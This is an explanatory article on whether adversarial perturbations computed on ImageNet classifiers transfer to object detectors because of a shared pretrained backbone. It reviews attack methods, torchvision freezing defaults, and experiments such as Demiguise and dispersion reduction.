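# Do adversarial images made on ImageNet classifiers fool object detectors because they share a pretrained backbone?

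## How a detector inherits a classifier's weights, and how to measure what that adds

An object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in a photograph, draws a box around each one and names its class. Developers usually start from an image classifier, a network that gives a whole picture a single label. They take one already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, remove its last layer and build the detector on the rest. Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, usually begin the same way. The inherited part, called the backbone, turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where certain patterns occur in it. The layers on top of the backbone, called the head, turn the feature maps into labels, boxes or pixel classes.

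Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to make a network err. Anyone can download the popular ImageNet classifiers, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on one of them and try it on a detector whose weights are secret. If the detector fails too, an obvious explanation is that it shares a backbone with the classifier, but perturbations also transfer between networks that have no weights in common.

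### Computing a perturbation

Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible without moving any pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, experimenters often set ε to 8 or 16, and 16 is about 6% of the range.

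The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time and cuts the total back to the budget:

δₜ₊₁ = clip_ε(δₜ + α · sign(∇L))

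MI-FGSM, the momentum variant, steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, followed by a step of α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the previous sum carries over to each step, and dividing by ‖∇L‖₁ (the sum of the gradient's absolute values) scales each new gradient to the same size.

An attacker who has the victim's own weights hardly needs momentum. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8 directly on a Faster R-CNN detector, and its accuracy score fell from 80.4 to between 0.0 and 0.2, depending on which part of the loss they attacked. An attacker without the victim's weights has to rely on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a source model and applying it unchanged to the victim. Momentum matters a good deal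 for transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on the classifier ResNet-50 with ten steps and ε = 16. The iterative attack without momentum fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images but the classifier Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. Adding momentum raised the Inception-v3 rate to 37.4%.

### Backbone and head in three networks

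Faster R-CNN works in two stages. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a version whose backbone is the 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG-16. In the first stage, a small network slides over the last feature map and, at each position, scores nine candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes as object or background. The second stage classifies up to 300 of the best candidates per image and refines their boxes. Both stages use the same feature map, so damage to it affects both the search for objects and their classification.

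YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) detects objects without a separate search stage. Its backbone is Darknet-53, a network with 53 convolutional layers that reaches 77.2% accuracy as an ImageNet classifier. Added layers predict boxes at three scales, with three boxes per grid cell. Each box has four coordinates, one score for the presence of an object and 80 class scores. For the finer scales, the added layers merge late feature maps with earlier ones, so they depend on more than the backbone's final output.

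DeepLabv3 is a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Its head runs several convolutions in parallel, each sampling the feature map at a different spacing to cover a larger or smaller area. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, attacked a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-101 backbone, among other models.

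Accuracy scores for detection and segmentation both use intersection over union (IoU), the area that a prediction and the correct answer share divided by the total area they cover. A detected box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box passes a threshold. For one class, average precision summarizes how many detections are correct and how many objects the detector finds as its confidence cutoff varies. The mean over classes is mAP. The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. On COCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 classes, YOLOv3 scores 57.9 at a threshold of 0.5 but 33.0 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For segmentation, mIoU is the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each class, averaged over classes. A stronger attack lowers mAP or mIoU but raises the attack success rate, which counts errors.

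### Which weights move in training

Ren and colleagues initialized the backbone of Faster R-CNN with ImageNet weights, which they already called standard practice in 2015, and the new layers with small random numbers. They then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained the pretrained weights further on the new task, using COCO or the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset, which has 20 classes. With VGG-16, they saved memory by tuning only the third group of convolutional layers and those above it, so the first four of the 13 convolutional layers kept their ImageNet weights.

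Torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch framework, has a similar default. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn*, the function `fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn` loads ImageNet weights into a ResNet-50 backbone and trains the three of its five blocks nearest the output. In Debian's *backbone_utils.py*, a packaged copy of the file that does the freezing, `layer2`, `layer3` and `layer4` train, while `conv1`, `bn1` and `layer1` stay frozen. The batch-normalization constants, which rescale the output of each layer, stay fixed throughout the backbone. Going by ResNet-50's layer sizes, `conv1` and `layer1` hold about 222,000 of the backbone's roughly 23.5 million weights, or just under 1%, and fine-tuning can change nearly all the rest.

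The defaults also differ between versions of the same detector. For `fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn_v2`, PyTorch sets no pretrained backbone, and without pretrained weights the library freezes nothing. A user who calls this function with no further arguments gets a randomly initialized network. (These defaults govern new training. They do not settle how PyTorch produced the finished COCO weights that it offers for download.)

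YOLO detectors differ more sharply in whether they start from ImageNet weights. On their project page, *YOLO* (2018), Redmon and Farhadi tell users that they can train YOLOv3 "from scratch", but the commands for both VOC and COCO load Darknet-53 weights from ImageNet. They use the phrase to mean only that users run the training themselves. YOLOv5, which Ultralytics released in 2020, does start from random weights. PyTorch's *YOLOv5* lists all the COCO checkpoints as trained for 300 epochs with settings files that have "scratch" in their names. Given Redmon and Farhadi's usage, that alone would be weak evidence, but Ultralytics' COCO training command passes an empty string for the starting weights, which its tutorial explains as random initialization. An ImageNet classifier and a standard YOLOv5 therefore have no inherited weights in common, so if perturbations transfer from one to the other,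 there must be another reason.

### Four things that "shared backbone" can mean

When a paper reports that source and victim share a ResNet-50 backbone, the phrase can cover any of the following:

- the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of layers;
- the same initial weights, meaning that the victim's training began from the source's weights;
- the same current weights, meaning that those values are still in place at the time of the attack;
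- the same pretraining data, usually ImageNet.

The four come apart in ordinary pairs of models, as the table shows.

| Source and victim | Architecture | Initial weights | Current weights | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50; a detector built on it, backbone fully frozen | same | same | same | same |
| ImageNet ResNet-50; a detector built on it with torchvision's default freezing | same | same | same in the first two blocks only | same |
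| ResNet-50 from one ImageNet training run; a detector built on another run | same | different | different | same |
| ImageNet ResNet-50; a ResNet-50 detector trained from scratch on COCO | same | different | different | victim has none |
| ImageNet VGG-16; a detector built on ImageNet ResNet-50 | different | different | different | same |

An experimenter can easily end up in the third row by accident. PyTorch publishes two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, V1 and V2, from separate training runs. Its Faster R-CNN function loads V1, but its default ResNet-50 classifier uses V2. An experimenter who attacks V2 and tests on a detector that began from V1 has matched the architecture and the data but not the weights.

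### What happens to the perturbation on its way to the head

The classifier computes c(φ(x)), where φ is the backbone and c is the classifier's last layer. The detector computes h(φ(x)), where h is its head. Adding a perturbation δ to the image x changes the features by Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x). If the detector's backbone is frozen, it is the same φ that the attacker worked on, so the detector's head receives φ(x) + Δ, with the same Δ as in the classifier.

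That does not necessarily make the detector err, because PGD chose δ to make c err, and a different head h might be insensitive to the same Δ. Lu and colleagues give a reason to expect otherwise, at least for attacks on the features themselves. Their attack does not use the classifier's labels. It reduces the standard deviation of the values in a feature map, much like lowering the contrast of a picture. If a later layer computes a score w · a from features a, then to a linear approximation the attack changes the score in proportion to −Cov(w, a), which is negative when the weights and features are positively correlated. A high score comes from such a correlation, so the attack lowers it. This applies whether the score stands for a class or for the presence of an object, because the argument does not depend on the classifier's task.

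Two practical details complicate the analysis even for a frozen backbone. First, torchvision's Faster R-CNN resizes each image so that its shorter side is 800 pixels, while Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16 at 224 × 224. Resizing alters the fine pattern of the perturbation, so φ no longer receives exactly the input that the attacker optimized. Second, a ResNet-50 classifier uses only the output of `layer4`, but the torchvision detector combines feature maps from all four numbered layers. With default freezing, the frozen case holds exactly for the map from `layer1`, but the other maps have passed through weights that fine-tuning may have changed.

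Fine-tuning replaces φ with a new function φ′, and the displacement becomes φ′(x + δ) − φ′(x). If φ′ is close to φ, most of the original displacement Δ remains. Fine-tuning usually changes the early layers least. A small linear example shows roughly how much of Δ remains.

Suppose a backbone has a single feature, a weighted sum of 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, where every weight is either +1 or −1. With ε = 0.01, the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 to the sum, so the feature rises by 10, though no single pixel has visibly changed.

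Suppose that fine-tuning flips the sign of 10% of the weights. The old perturbation still pushes the feature up by 9 through the 900 unchanged weights, but it pushes the feature down by 1 through the 100 flipped ones. The net shift is 8, four fifths of what an attacker with the new weights could achieve. In general, flipping a fraction p of the signs leaves a shift of 10 × (1 − 2p), which falls linearly to zero at p = 0.5.

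If the victim's weights are instead random signs chosen independently of the source's, about half will match. The shift then averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so a shift of 8 would be about 25 standard deviations from the average. By this calculation, inherited weights would explain nearly all transfer, and a detector trained from scratch would be almost immune to classifier attacks.

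The toy example reaches that result by leaving out learning. Networks trained separately from random weights on similar photographs come to respond to similar edges, textures and shapes, so their features agree more than they would by chance. How much transfer remains after random initialization has to be measured. Suppose that an independently trained network agreed with the source on 60% of the signs. The same perturbation would then shift its feature by 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. The inherited weights would account for 6 of the 8 units, and the other 2 would have been there without them. This subtraction is the right idea for real networks too, although they can't be compared weight by weight, because two training runs can learn the same feature in different places.

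### The backbone effect as a difference of differences

A high transfer score is weak evidence of what caused the transfer. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues, the highest scores come from attacks more elaborate than MI-FGSM. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 with one of these attacks, GRA, fooled Inception-v3 on 81.9% of images and VGG-16 on 84.6%, though neither model shares ResNet-50's architecture or weights. If one of them had been a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, a score above 80% would have looked like proof that the backbone was responsible.

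Victim models also differ in how easily any perturbation makes them misclassify an image. With plain MI-FGSM on the same source, the success rate was 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT, a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified adversarial image as a success, so their rates may include images the model would have misclassified without the attack. Against a classifier hardened by adversarial training, three attacks of very different strength all scored between 39.7% and 40.6%, which looks more like the model's ordinary error rate than successful transfer.

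To allow for strong sources and fragile victims one needs at least four measurements. Let a(S, V) be the attack success when the perturbation comes from source S and the victim is V. Let S and V share a backbone, and let S′ and V′ be another source and another victim outside that pairing. The backbone effect is

[a(S, V) − a(S′, V)] − [a(S, V′) − a(S′, V′)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the matching source over the other source on the matching victim. Some of this advantage may exist because S yields stronger perturbations against every victim. The second bracket measures the advantage of S on a victim that shares a backbone with neither source, so subtracting it removes that part. If attack success is the sum of a source strength, a victim fragility and a bonus β for a shared backbone, each strength and each fragility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving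 only β.

The backbone effect can be much smaller than the raw drop in mAP, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that perturbations made on a ResNet-50 classifier lower the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone by 40 points, and perturbations made on VGG-16 lower it by 30. For YOLOv3, which has a Darknet-53 backbone, the drops are 22 and 15. The backbone effect is then (40 − 30) − (22 − 15) = 3 points, less than a tenth of the 40-point drop.

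With mAP, a is the drop from the score on clean images. Both terms in a bracket concern the same victim, so the clean score cancels, and the calculation works even if a paper reports only the mAP under attack. The clean score does not cancel if a is expressed as a percentage of it. If S′ and V′ also share a backbone, as they do in a study that crosses two classifiers with the two detectors built on them, the formula adds two bonuses, and halving the result gives their average.

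A harder problem is that mAP cannot fall below zero. When Lu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on VGG-16 at ε = 16, the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell to 4.9 on COCO. A source that shared the detector's backbone could have lowered the score by at most 4.9 more points. The formula would give a small number here even if inherited weights had a large influence at smaller ε, so the experiment has to use an ε at which the detectors still partly work under attacks from both sources.

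What β measures depends on the choice of S′ and V′. If S′ is VGG-16, β combines the effect of ResNet-50's architecture with that of its weights. To isolate the effect of the inherited weights, S′ must have the same architecture and pretraining data as S but come from a separate training run, and V′ must have inherited from neither source. PyTorch's two public ResNet-50 classifiers, V1 and V2, come close to such a pair of sources. For a detector that started from V1, V1 serves as S and V2 as S′. Their training recipes differ, so one may well yield stronger perturbations than the other, but the second bracket removes this difference as long as it is similar on both victims.

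## Two direct tests on detectors built on ResNet-50

Two early papers, from 2018 and 2021, computed perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested them on detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. The perturbations had no visible effect on any detector in the 2018 paper, but in the 2021 paper they fooled Faster R-CNN on 47.8% of images with one attack and 82.7% with another. Both papers cast doubt on the idea that a shared backbone helps the attacker, but neither has enough evidence to fully support its conclusion.

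### No visible effect in 2018

In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) computed perturbations on the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used FGSM and two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool treats the borders between classes as flat and moves the image step by step across the nearest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that drops to zero once the classifier gives the wrong label.

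They tried the images on Faster R-CNN and on RetinaNet, which has no separate search stage, both with ResNet-50 backbones. They also tried Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object pixel by pixel, with a ResNet-101 backbone. They saw no discernible difference between the results for clean and perturbed images.

Gurbaxani and Mishra's evidence is one pair of pictures for detection and one for segmentation. They name IoU as their main measure but report neither IoU nor mAP for any detector, and a loss of five or ten points of mAP could easily go unnoticed in so few pictures. They also don't say which classifier and attack produced the pictures, so a reader can't tell whether the source and victim shared a backbone in these examples. A side test suggests how much judging by eye can miss. They gave perturbed images to a captioning network with a VGG-16 backbone and described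 the captions as identical, but for one photograph the caption changed from a player throwing a baseball to a player swinging a bat.

The attacks may also have been weak. Gurbaxani and Mishra ran targeted versions of FGSM and C&W, which aim for one chosen wrong label. For FGSM the label was "tennis ball", which is not a class in a COCO detector. The target did not transfer even to another classifier. ResNet-50 classified one image as a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence, but VGG-16 classified the same image as a golden retriever. Gurbaxani and Mishra also set ε to 0.3 without stating the scale. On a scale of 0 to 1, that is about 77 of 255 gray levels, which is plainly visible, but on a scale of 0 to 255 it is less than one level.

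### Cropping or rescaling?

Gurbaxani and Mishra attribute the result to cropping. They say that a detector draws boxes and passes each one to a classifier, which amounts to cutting the object out of the picture, and that this cropping destroys the perturbation. In an earlier test on the tennis-ball image, removing one row of pixels lowered ResNet-50's confidence in "tennis ball" from 75.65% to 50.25%. After they also removed two columns, ResNet-50 again labeled the image a retriever.

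In Faster R-CNN, as Ren and colleagues designed it, the backbone processes the whole image once, and the second stage takes each candidate's features from the resulting feature map. The backbone therefore processes the full perturbation, both inside the box and around it, so the cropping explanation does not fit. That explanation would suit R-CNN, an older detector that ran its network on each region separately. It cannot apply to RetinaNet, which has no region stage.

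Rescaling is a more likely cause. Ren and colleagues resize each image until its shorter side is 600 pixels, and torchvision's version uses 800. A 224 × 224 image is therefore enlarged by a factor of 2.7 or 3.6 before it reaches the backbone. A perturbation that alternated from one pixel to the next now alternates every three or four pixels, and filters only a few pixels wide respond to it differently.

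When Gurbaxani and Mishra magnified part of the tennis-ball image, the label returned to "Labrador retriever", which suggests the same thing. Their cropping test may also have involved rescaling, because a standard ResNet-50 classifier takes 224 × 224 images, and they would have had to stretch or pad the cropped ones to fit. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which uses cropping and rescaling together as a defense, attributes the benefit to a shift in the perturbation's position.

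In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of rescaling adversarial images with the classifier's weights unchanged. They computed perturbations for 500 images at 330 × 330 pixels, then enlarged the perturbed images to 331 × 331 and classified them again. On a 101-layer ResNet, the enlargement raised accuracy from 1.0% to 98.6% under DeepFool and from 1.0% to 94.8% under C&W. It had much less effect on FGSM, where accuracy at ε = 10 rose only from 23.8% to 32.6%.

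So DeepFool and C&W images can fail even on the network that produced them. A detector could contain every weight of the source network and still not be fooled by the enlarged images, so Gurbaxani and Mishra's null result for these two attacks provides almost no evidence about shared backbones. Their FGSM result is harder to attribute to rescaling, although enlarging an image by a factor of three is a far bigger disturbance than a change of one pixel.

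Chow, Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on a detector in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020). They computed perturbations directly on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone at 600 × 600 pixels, then tested the same detector on the same images enlarged to 800 × 800. Its mAP on clean images at 800 × 800 was 67.76. Under RAP, which attacks the stage that searches for candidate boxes, mAP was 4.78 at the original size but rose to 50.12 after enlargement. TOG, which attacks the object, box and class losses together, remained almost as effective, with mAP at 2.64 before enlargement and 3.86 after. Chow and colleagues resized by copying the nearest pixel because they found that this preserved the perturbation better, so smoother interpolation may weaken the attacks more.

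Shrinking the image hurt TOG far more, and at 300 × 300 the detector recovered to 50.15. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) gives a reason that applies to perturbations resembling white noise, which keep only 1/s² of their energy when the image is shrunk by a factor of s, or a quarter at half size. Enlarging does not lose energy this way, so it can explain a complete failure only when the attack depends on fine detail, as DeepFool, C&W and RAP seem to. Testing whether rescaling was responsible for the 2018 result would require computing the perturbations at the size the detector's backbone receives, which Gurbaxani and Mishra did not do.

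### The Demiguise test on 1,000 images

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, replaced example pictures with counts. Most attacks limit how far each pixel may move. Demiguise penalizes a change in how the picture looks, which it measures with a VGG network pretrained on image classification. The distance between the original x and the altered image x′ is

D(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ωₗ ⊙ (θₗ,ₕ𝓌 − θ′ₗ,ₕ𝓌)‖²

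Here θ and θ′ are the normalized VGG features of the two images at layer l and position (h, w), Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's feature map, and ωₗ weights its channels. The formula squares the weighted feature differences, averages them over positions and sums the results over five layers. The Demiguise version of C&W then minimizes λ · D(x, x′) + f(x′), where f is the usual penalty for not fooling the source classifier and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting perturbations change pixel values a lot but look more like changes in lighting or contrast than like noise, which probably helps them survive enlargement.

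Demiguise also has a version based on MI-FGSM, which uses 70 steps and ε = 0.4. If ε is measured on pixel values between 0 and 1, each value can change by up to 102 on the 0 to 255 scale. If it is measured on the normalized values that torchvision classifiers take as input, the limit is about 23 on the same scale. Both limits are above the customary 16.

The source classifiers were ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2, and the 1,000 photographs came from ten ImageNet classes. The target detectors were PyTorch's Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and the original YOLOv3, whose backbone is Darknet-53. An image counted as a success if the detector mislabeled it or did not label it, but detecting extra objects did not count.

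The source classifier and the victim detector probably shared pretrained weights as well as an architecture. Wang, Wu and colleagues took both the ResNet-50 classifier and the Faster R-CNN from torchvision. In an older version of the documentation for PyTorch's *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, users can choose whether to load ImageNet weights for the backbone but not which set, which suggests that there was only one set at the time and that both models came from it. If PyTorch trained its released detector with the default freezing, the first two blocks of the backbone still matched the classifier exactly.

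| Source | C&W version: Faster R-CNN | C&W version: YOLOv3 | MI-FGSM version: Faster R-CNN | MI-FGSM version: YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 25.0% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| VGG-19 | 78.2% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.4% | 89.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.3% | 78.0% | 82.6% | 89.1% |

In the C&W columns, ResNet-50 was the worst of the four sources against a detector built on ResNet-50. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone does not necessarily add to transfer. That is correct as a statement about which source an attacker should pick, but ResNet-50 was also the worst source against YOLOv3, by a much wider margin.

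The paper does not compute the difference of differences, but its table supplies the four numbers. With VGG-19 as the source for comparison, the C&W version gives

(47.8 − 78.2) − (25.0 − 78.8) = −30.4 + 53.8 = +23.4 points

Replacing VGG-19 with Inception-v3 gives +22.8, and replacing it with MobileNet-v2 gives +22.5. On this reading, the shared backbone contributed about 23 points, and the ResNet-50 perturbations would have done even worse against Faster R-CNN without it. For the MI-FGSM version, the same calculation gives −0.1, −0.4 and −0.6, all close to zero.

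### What else could produce 23 points

Sampling error is too small to explain the figure. Each percentage is based on 1,000 images, so the standard error of the result is roughly 3 points. However, the images cover only ten classes, which are a narrow sample of ImageNet.

A more serious problem is that the result depends entirely on one weak source. Under C&W, comparing any two of VGG-19, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2 gives an effect of less than one point. The 23-point effect appears only because the ResNet-50 perturbations transferred poorly to both detectors, and more poorly to YOLOv3. Weak perturbations may simply fool Faster R-CNN more easily than YOLOv3, while the rates for both level off near 78% under stronger ones. In that case, any weak source would produce the same pattern, whatever its architecture. An experimenter could check this by weakening the VGG-19 perturbations until they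 fool YOLOv3 on 25% of images. If they then fooled Faster R-CNN on about 48%, the apparent backbone effect would disappear.

It is unclear why ResNet-50 was such a weak source. Its perturbations fooled ResNet-50 itself on every image, and on 85.1% of images after JPEG compression, compared with 76.7% to 84.4% for the other three classifiers, so they do not seem to have been unusually fragile. A C&W attack generally gains little from pushing an image much past the point where the source errs, so low transfer would be expected, and the 78% that the other three sources reached is more surprising.

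The types of error also fit poorly with a backbone effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues list unlabeled and mislabeled images separately, so the same subtraction can be done for each. With VGG-19 as the comparison, unlabeled images give (337 − 579) − (197 − 413) = −26, or −2.6 points. Mislabeled images give (215 − 395) − (86 − 557) = +291, or +29.1 points. (Some images are in both groups, so the two results do not add up to 23.4.) The other two sources give nearly the same split. Damage to inherited features should make Faster R-CNN miss objects as well as mislabel them. Here the whole effect comes from wrong labels, and most of it comes from YOLOv3, which mislabeled 557 images made on VGG-19 but only 86 made on ResNet-50.

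The paper gives no count for unperturbed images. It also does not name its ten ImageNet classes, and some may have no counterpart among COCO's 80. A detector would fail on photographs from those classes even without an attack. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested YOLOv3 on images of objects in unusual poses that had fooled an ImageNet classifier, and it avoided this problem by keeping only the 13 objects whose classes occur in both datasets.

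A fixed rate of errors on clean images cancels out of the formula, but it can change what the result means. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the ResNet-50 perturbations from the C&W version had no effect, and that the failure rates of 47.8% for Faster R-CNN and 25.0% for YOLOv3 were the detectors' error rates on clean images. The VGG-19 perturbations would then have raised the failure rate by 30.4 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 53.8 on YOLOv3. The formula would still return +23.4, although the shared backbone had contributed nothing. The published table can't rule this out because it has no row for clean images.

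The VGG network inside the attack also complicates the comparison, because every Demiguise perturbation depends on VGG features as well as on the source classifier. In the C&W version, the perceptual term keeps the VGG features close to their original values, so it steers the perturbations from all four sources away from changes that VGG is sensitive to. This effect cancels in the subtraction if it changes the strength of every perturbation by the same amount, but not if it weakens those made on ResNet-50 more than the others. VGG-19 is an awkward source for comparison regardless, because the attack has to make one VGG network err while keeping the features of another (or of the same one) nearly unchanged.

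The MI-FGSM version may also attack VGG. Wang, Wu and colleagues add λ times the gradient of D to the gradient of the classification loss. MI-FGSM changes the image in the direction that increases this sum, so a positive λ would push the VGG features away from those of the original image. The paper does not give the sign of λ. If it was positive, the attacks made on all four sources also targeted the same VGG network, which would help to explain why their scores against each detector differ by less than one point.

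A ceiling effect would explain the close agreement just as well. Every MI-FGSM source reached 82.4% to 82.7% on Faster R-CNN and 89.1% to 89.8% on YOLOv3, so a matching backbone had almost no room to strengthen the attack at this ε.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which studies classifiers that separate real from synthetic images, also finds that the choice of attack matters. A shared backbone affected transfer more under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data affected it more under a variant of C&W. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that the backbone plays the larger role in transfer between detection and segmentation models. The Demiguise table cannot separate the effect of the backbone from that of the pretraining data, because all four source models and the backbones of both detectors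 were first trained on ImageNet.

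## Classifier attacks that fool detectors with a different backbone

In the Demiguise test, VGG-19 was a better source than ResNet-50 against a detector built on ResNet-50, but that comparison depended on one weak source. Lu and colleagues collected far more data on transfer between different backbones in their experiments with dispersion reduction. They tested perturbations from three ImageNet classifiers on five detectors and two segmentation networks. None of those models used any of the three classifiers as its backbone, so inherited weights cannot explain any of the transfer they found.

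### Lowering the contrast of a feature map

To carry out dispersion reduction, the attacker picks one middle layer of a public classifier and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier up to that layer and record the feature map.
2. Compute the standard deviation of the values in the map.
3. Compute the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to the pixels, and change the image in the direction that lowers it.
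4. Clip every pixel value to within ε = 16 of the original.

Lu and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a step size of 4. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), points out that the attack reaches its optimum when every value in the feature map is the same. Such a map would contain no information about where an object is, though the budget limits how close the attack can get to it.

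To a linear approximation, the attack lowers a later layer's score y = w · a in proportion to Cov(w, a), because it moves each of the n features some fraction κ of the way toward their mean ā:

a′ᵢ = aᵢ − κ(aᵢ − ā)

The score then changes by

Δy = −κ · Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā) = −κ(n − 1) · Cov(w, a)

Suppose four features have the values 9, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 3, and the score equals the first feature. With κ = 0.25, the features become 7.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the score falls from 9 to 7.5.

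The argument assumes that everything after the attacked layer acts as one weighted sum, but in VGG-16 six more convolutional layers follow the layer that Lu and colleagues attack. It also assumes that a high score comes from a positive covariance between weights and features. If the score in the example were the plain sum of the four features, it would be 12 both before and after the attack, because their mean does not change.

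Lower scores also don't necessarily make a classifier wrong. The attack shrinks the covariance part of every class's score by the same factor, so if the scores differed only in that part, the top class would stay the same. The argument therefore fits detectors better than classifiers, because a detector discards boxes whose scores are too low, while a classifier picks the class with the highest score, however low it is.

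The most important assumption here is that the victim's features resemble the source's. This is guaranteed when the detector inherits the source's backbone and keeps it frozen. For any other backbone, Lu and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the early layers of most vision networks detect similar simple patterns. Their experiments on unrelated backbones in effect test this hypothesis.

### Which layer to attack

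Lu and colleagues attacked several layers of VGG-16 and tested the images on the detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and the segmentation networks DeepLabv3 and FCN. Attacking the middle layers degraded these models most and also reduced the standard deviation of the layer's output most. They suggest that the pixel budget limits the attack on early layers, while in late layers the standard deviation is already small. For the main experiments they chose layer conv3-3 of VGG-16 and comparable middle layers of Inception-v3 and ResNet-152.

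The middle layer of ResNet-152 is a doubtful choice for attacking detectors. Jia and colleagues compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16 as the source, the middle layer worked best against both detectors, lowering RetinaNet to 18.3 mAP and YOLOv3 to 33.8. With ResNet-152, the deep layer worked better than the middle one, lowering RetinaNet to 20.5 rather than 29.5 and YOLOv3 to 38.5 rather than 41.6. The middle layer of ResNet-152 was best only against classifiers. Lu and colleagues used it against detectors too, so their results may understate how well dispersion reduction works from a ResNet.

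### Results on five detectors

The table gives mAP under attack on 1,000 COCO images. SSD is another detector without a separate search stage. "PGD, 20" uses 20 steps of size 1, while "PGD, 100" and DR (dispersion reduction) both use 100 steps of size 4.

| Source and attack | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | SSD (MobileNet) | RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
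| VGG-16: PGD, 20 | 33.5 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| VGG-16: PGD, 100 | 21.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| VGG-16: DR | 19.8 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Inception-v3: PGD, 20 | 46.8 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Inception-v3: PGD, 100 | 35.3 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |
| Inception-v3: DR | 24.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-152: PGD, 20 | 39.4 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-152: PGD, 100 | 28.8 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
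| ResNet-152: DR | 22.7 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The 2019 preprint doesn't give these detectors' scores on clean COCO images, so the table shows how much accuracy remained after the attack but not how much the attack removed. Published scores are a poor substitute because the adversarial images were 224 × 224 pixels (299 × 299 for Inception-v3), and shrinking a photograph to that size probably makes a detector miss some small objects even without an attack.

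A second experiment, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues treated each detector's predictions on the clean images as the correct answers, so its clean score was 100. Twenty steps of plain PGD on VGG-16, which shares no weights with Faster R-CNN, lowered that detector's score to 6.4 and YOLOv3's to 31.6. Dispersion reduction lowered them to 1.2 and 17.0.

Part of the apparent advantage of dispersion reduction comes from its longer run. From VGG-16, Faster R-CNN drops from 9.7 under 20-step PGD to 2.5 under dispersion reduction, but 100 steps of PGD already bring it to 4.9. The averages have a similar flaw. Lu and colleagues report a mean of 12.8 mAP for dispersion reduction on COCO and VOC, against 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best of its rivals. (TI-DIM is a variant of MI-FGSM that randomly transforms the image at each step and averages the gradient over shifted copies.)

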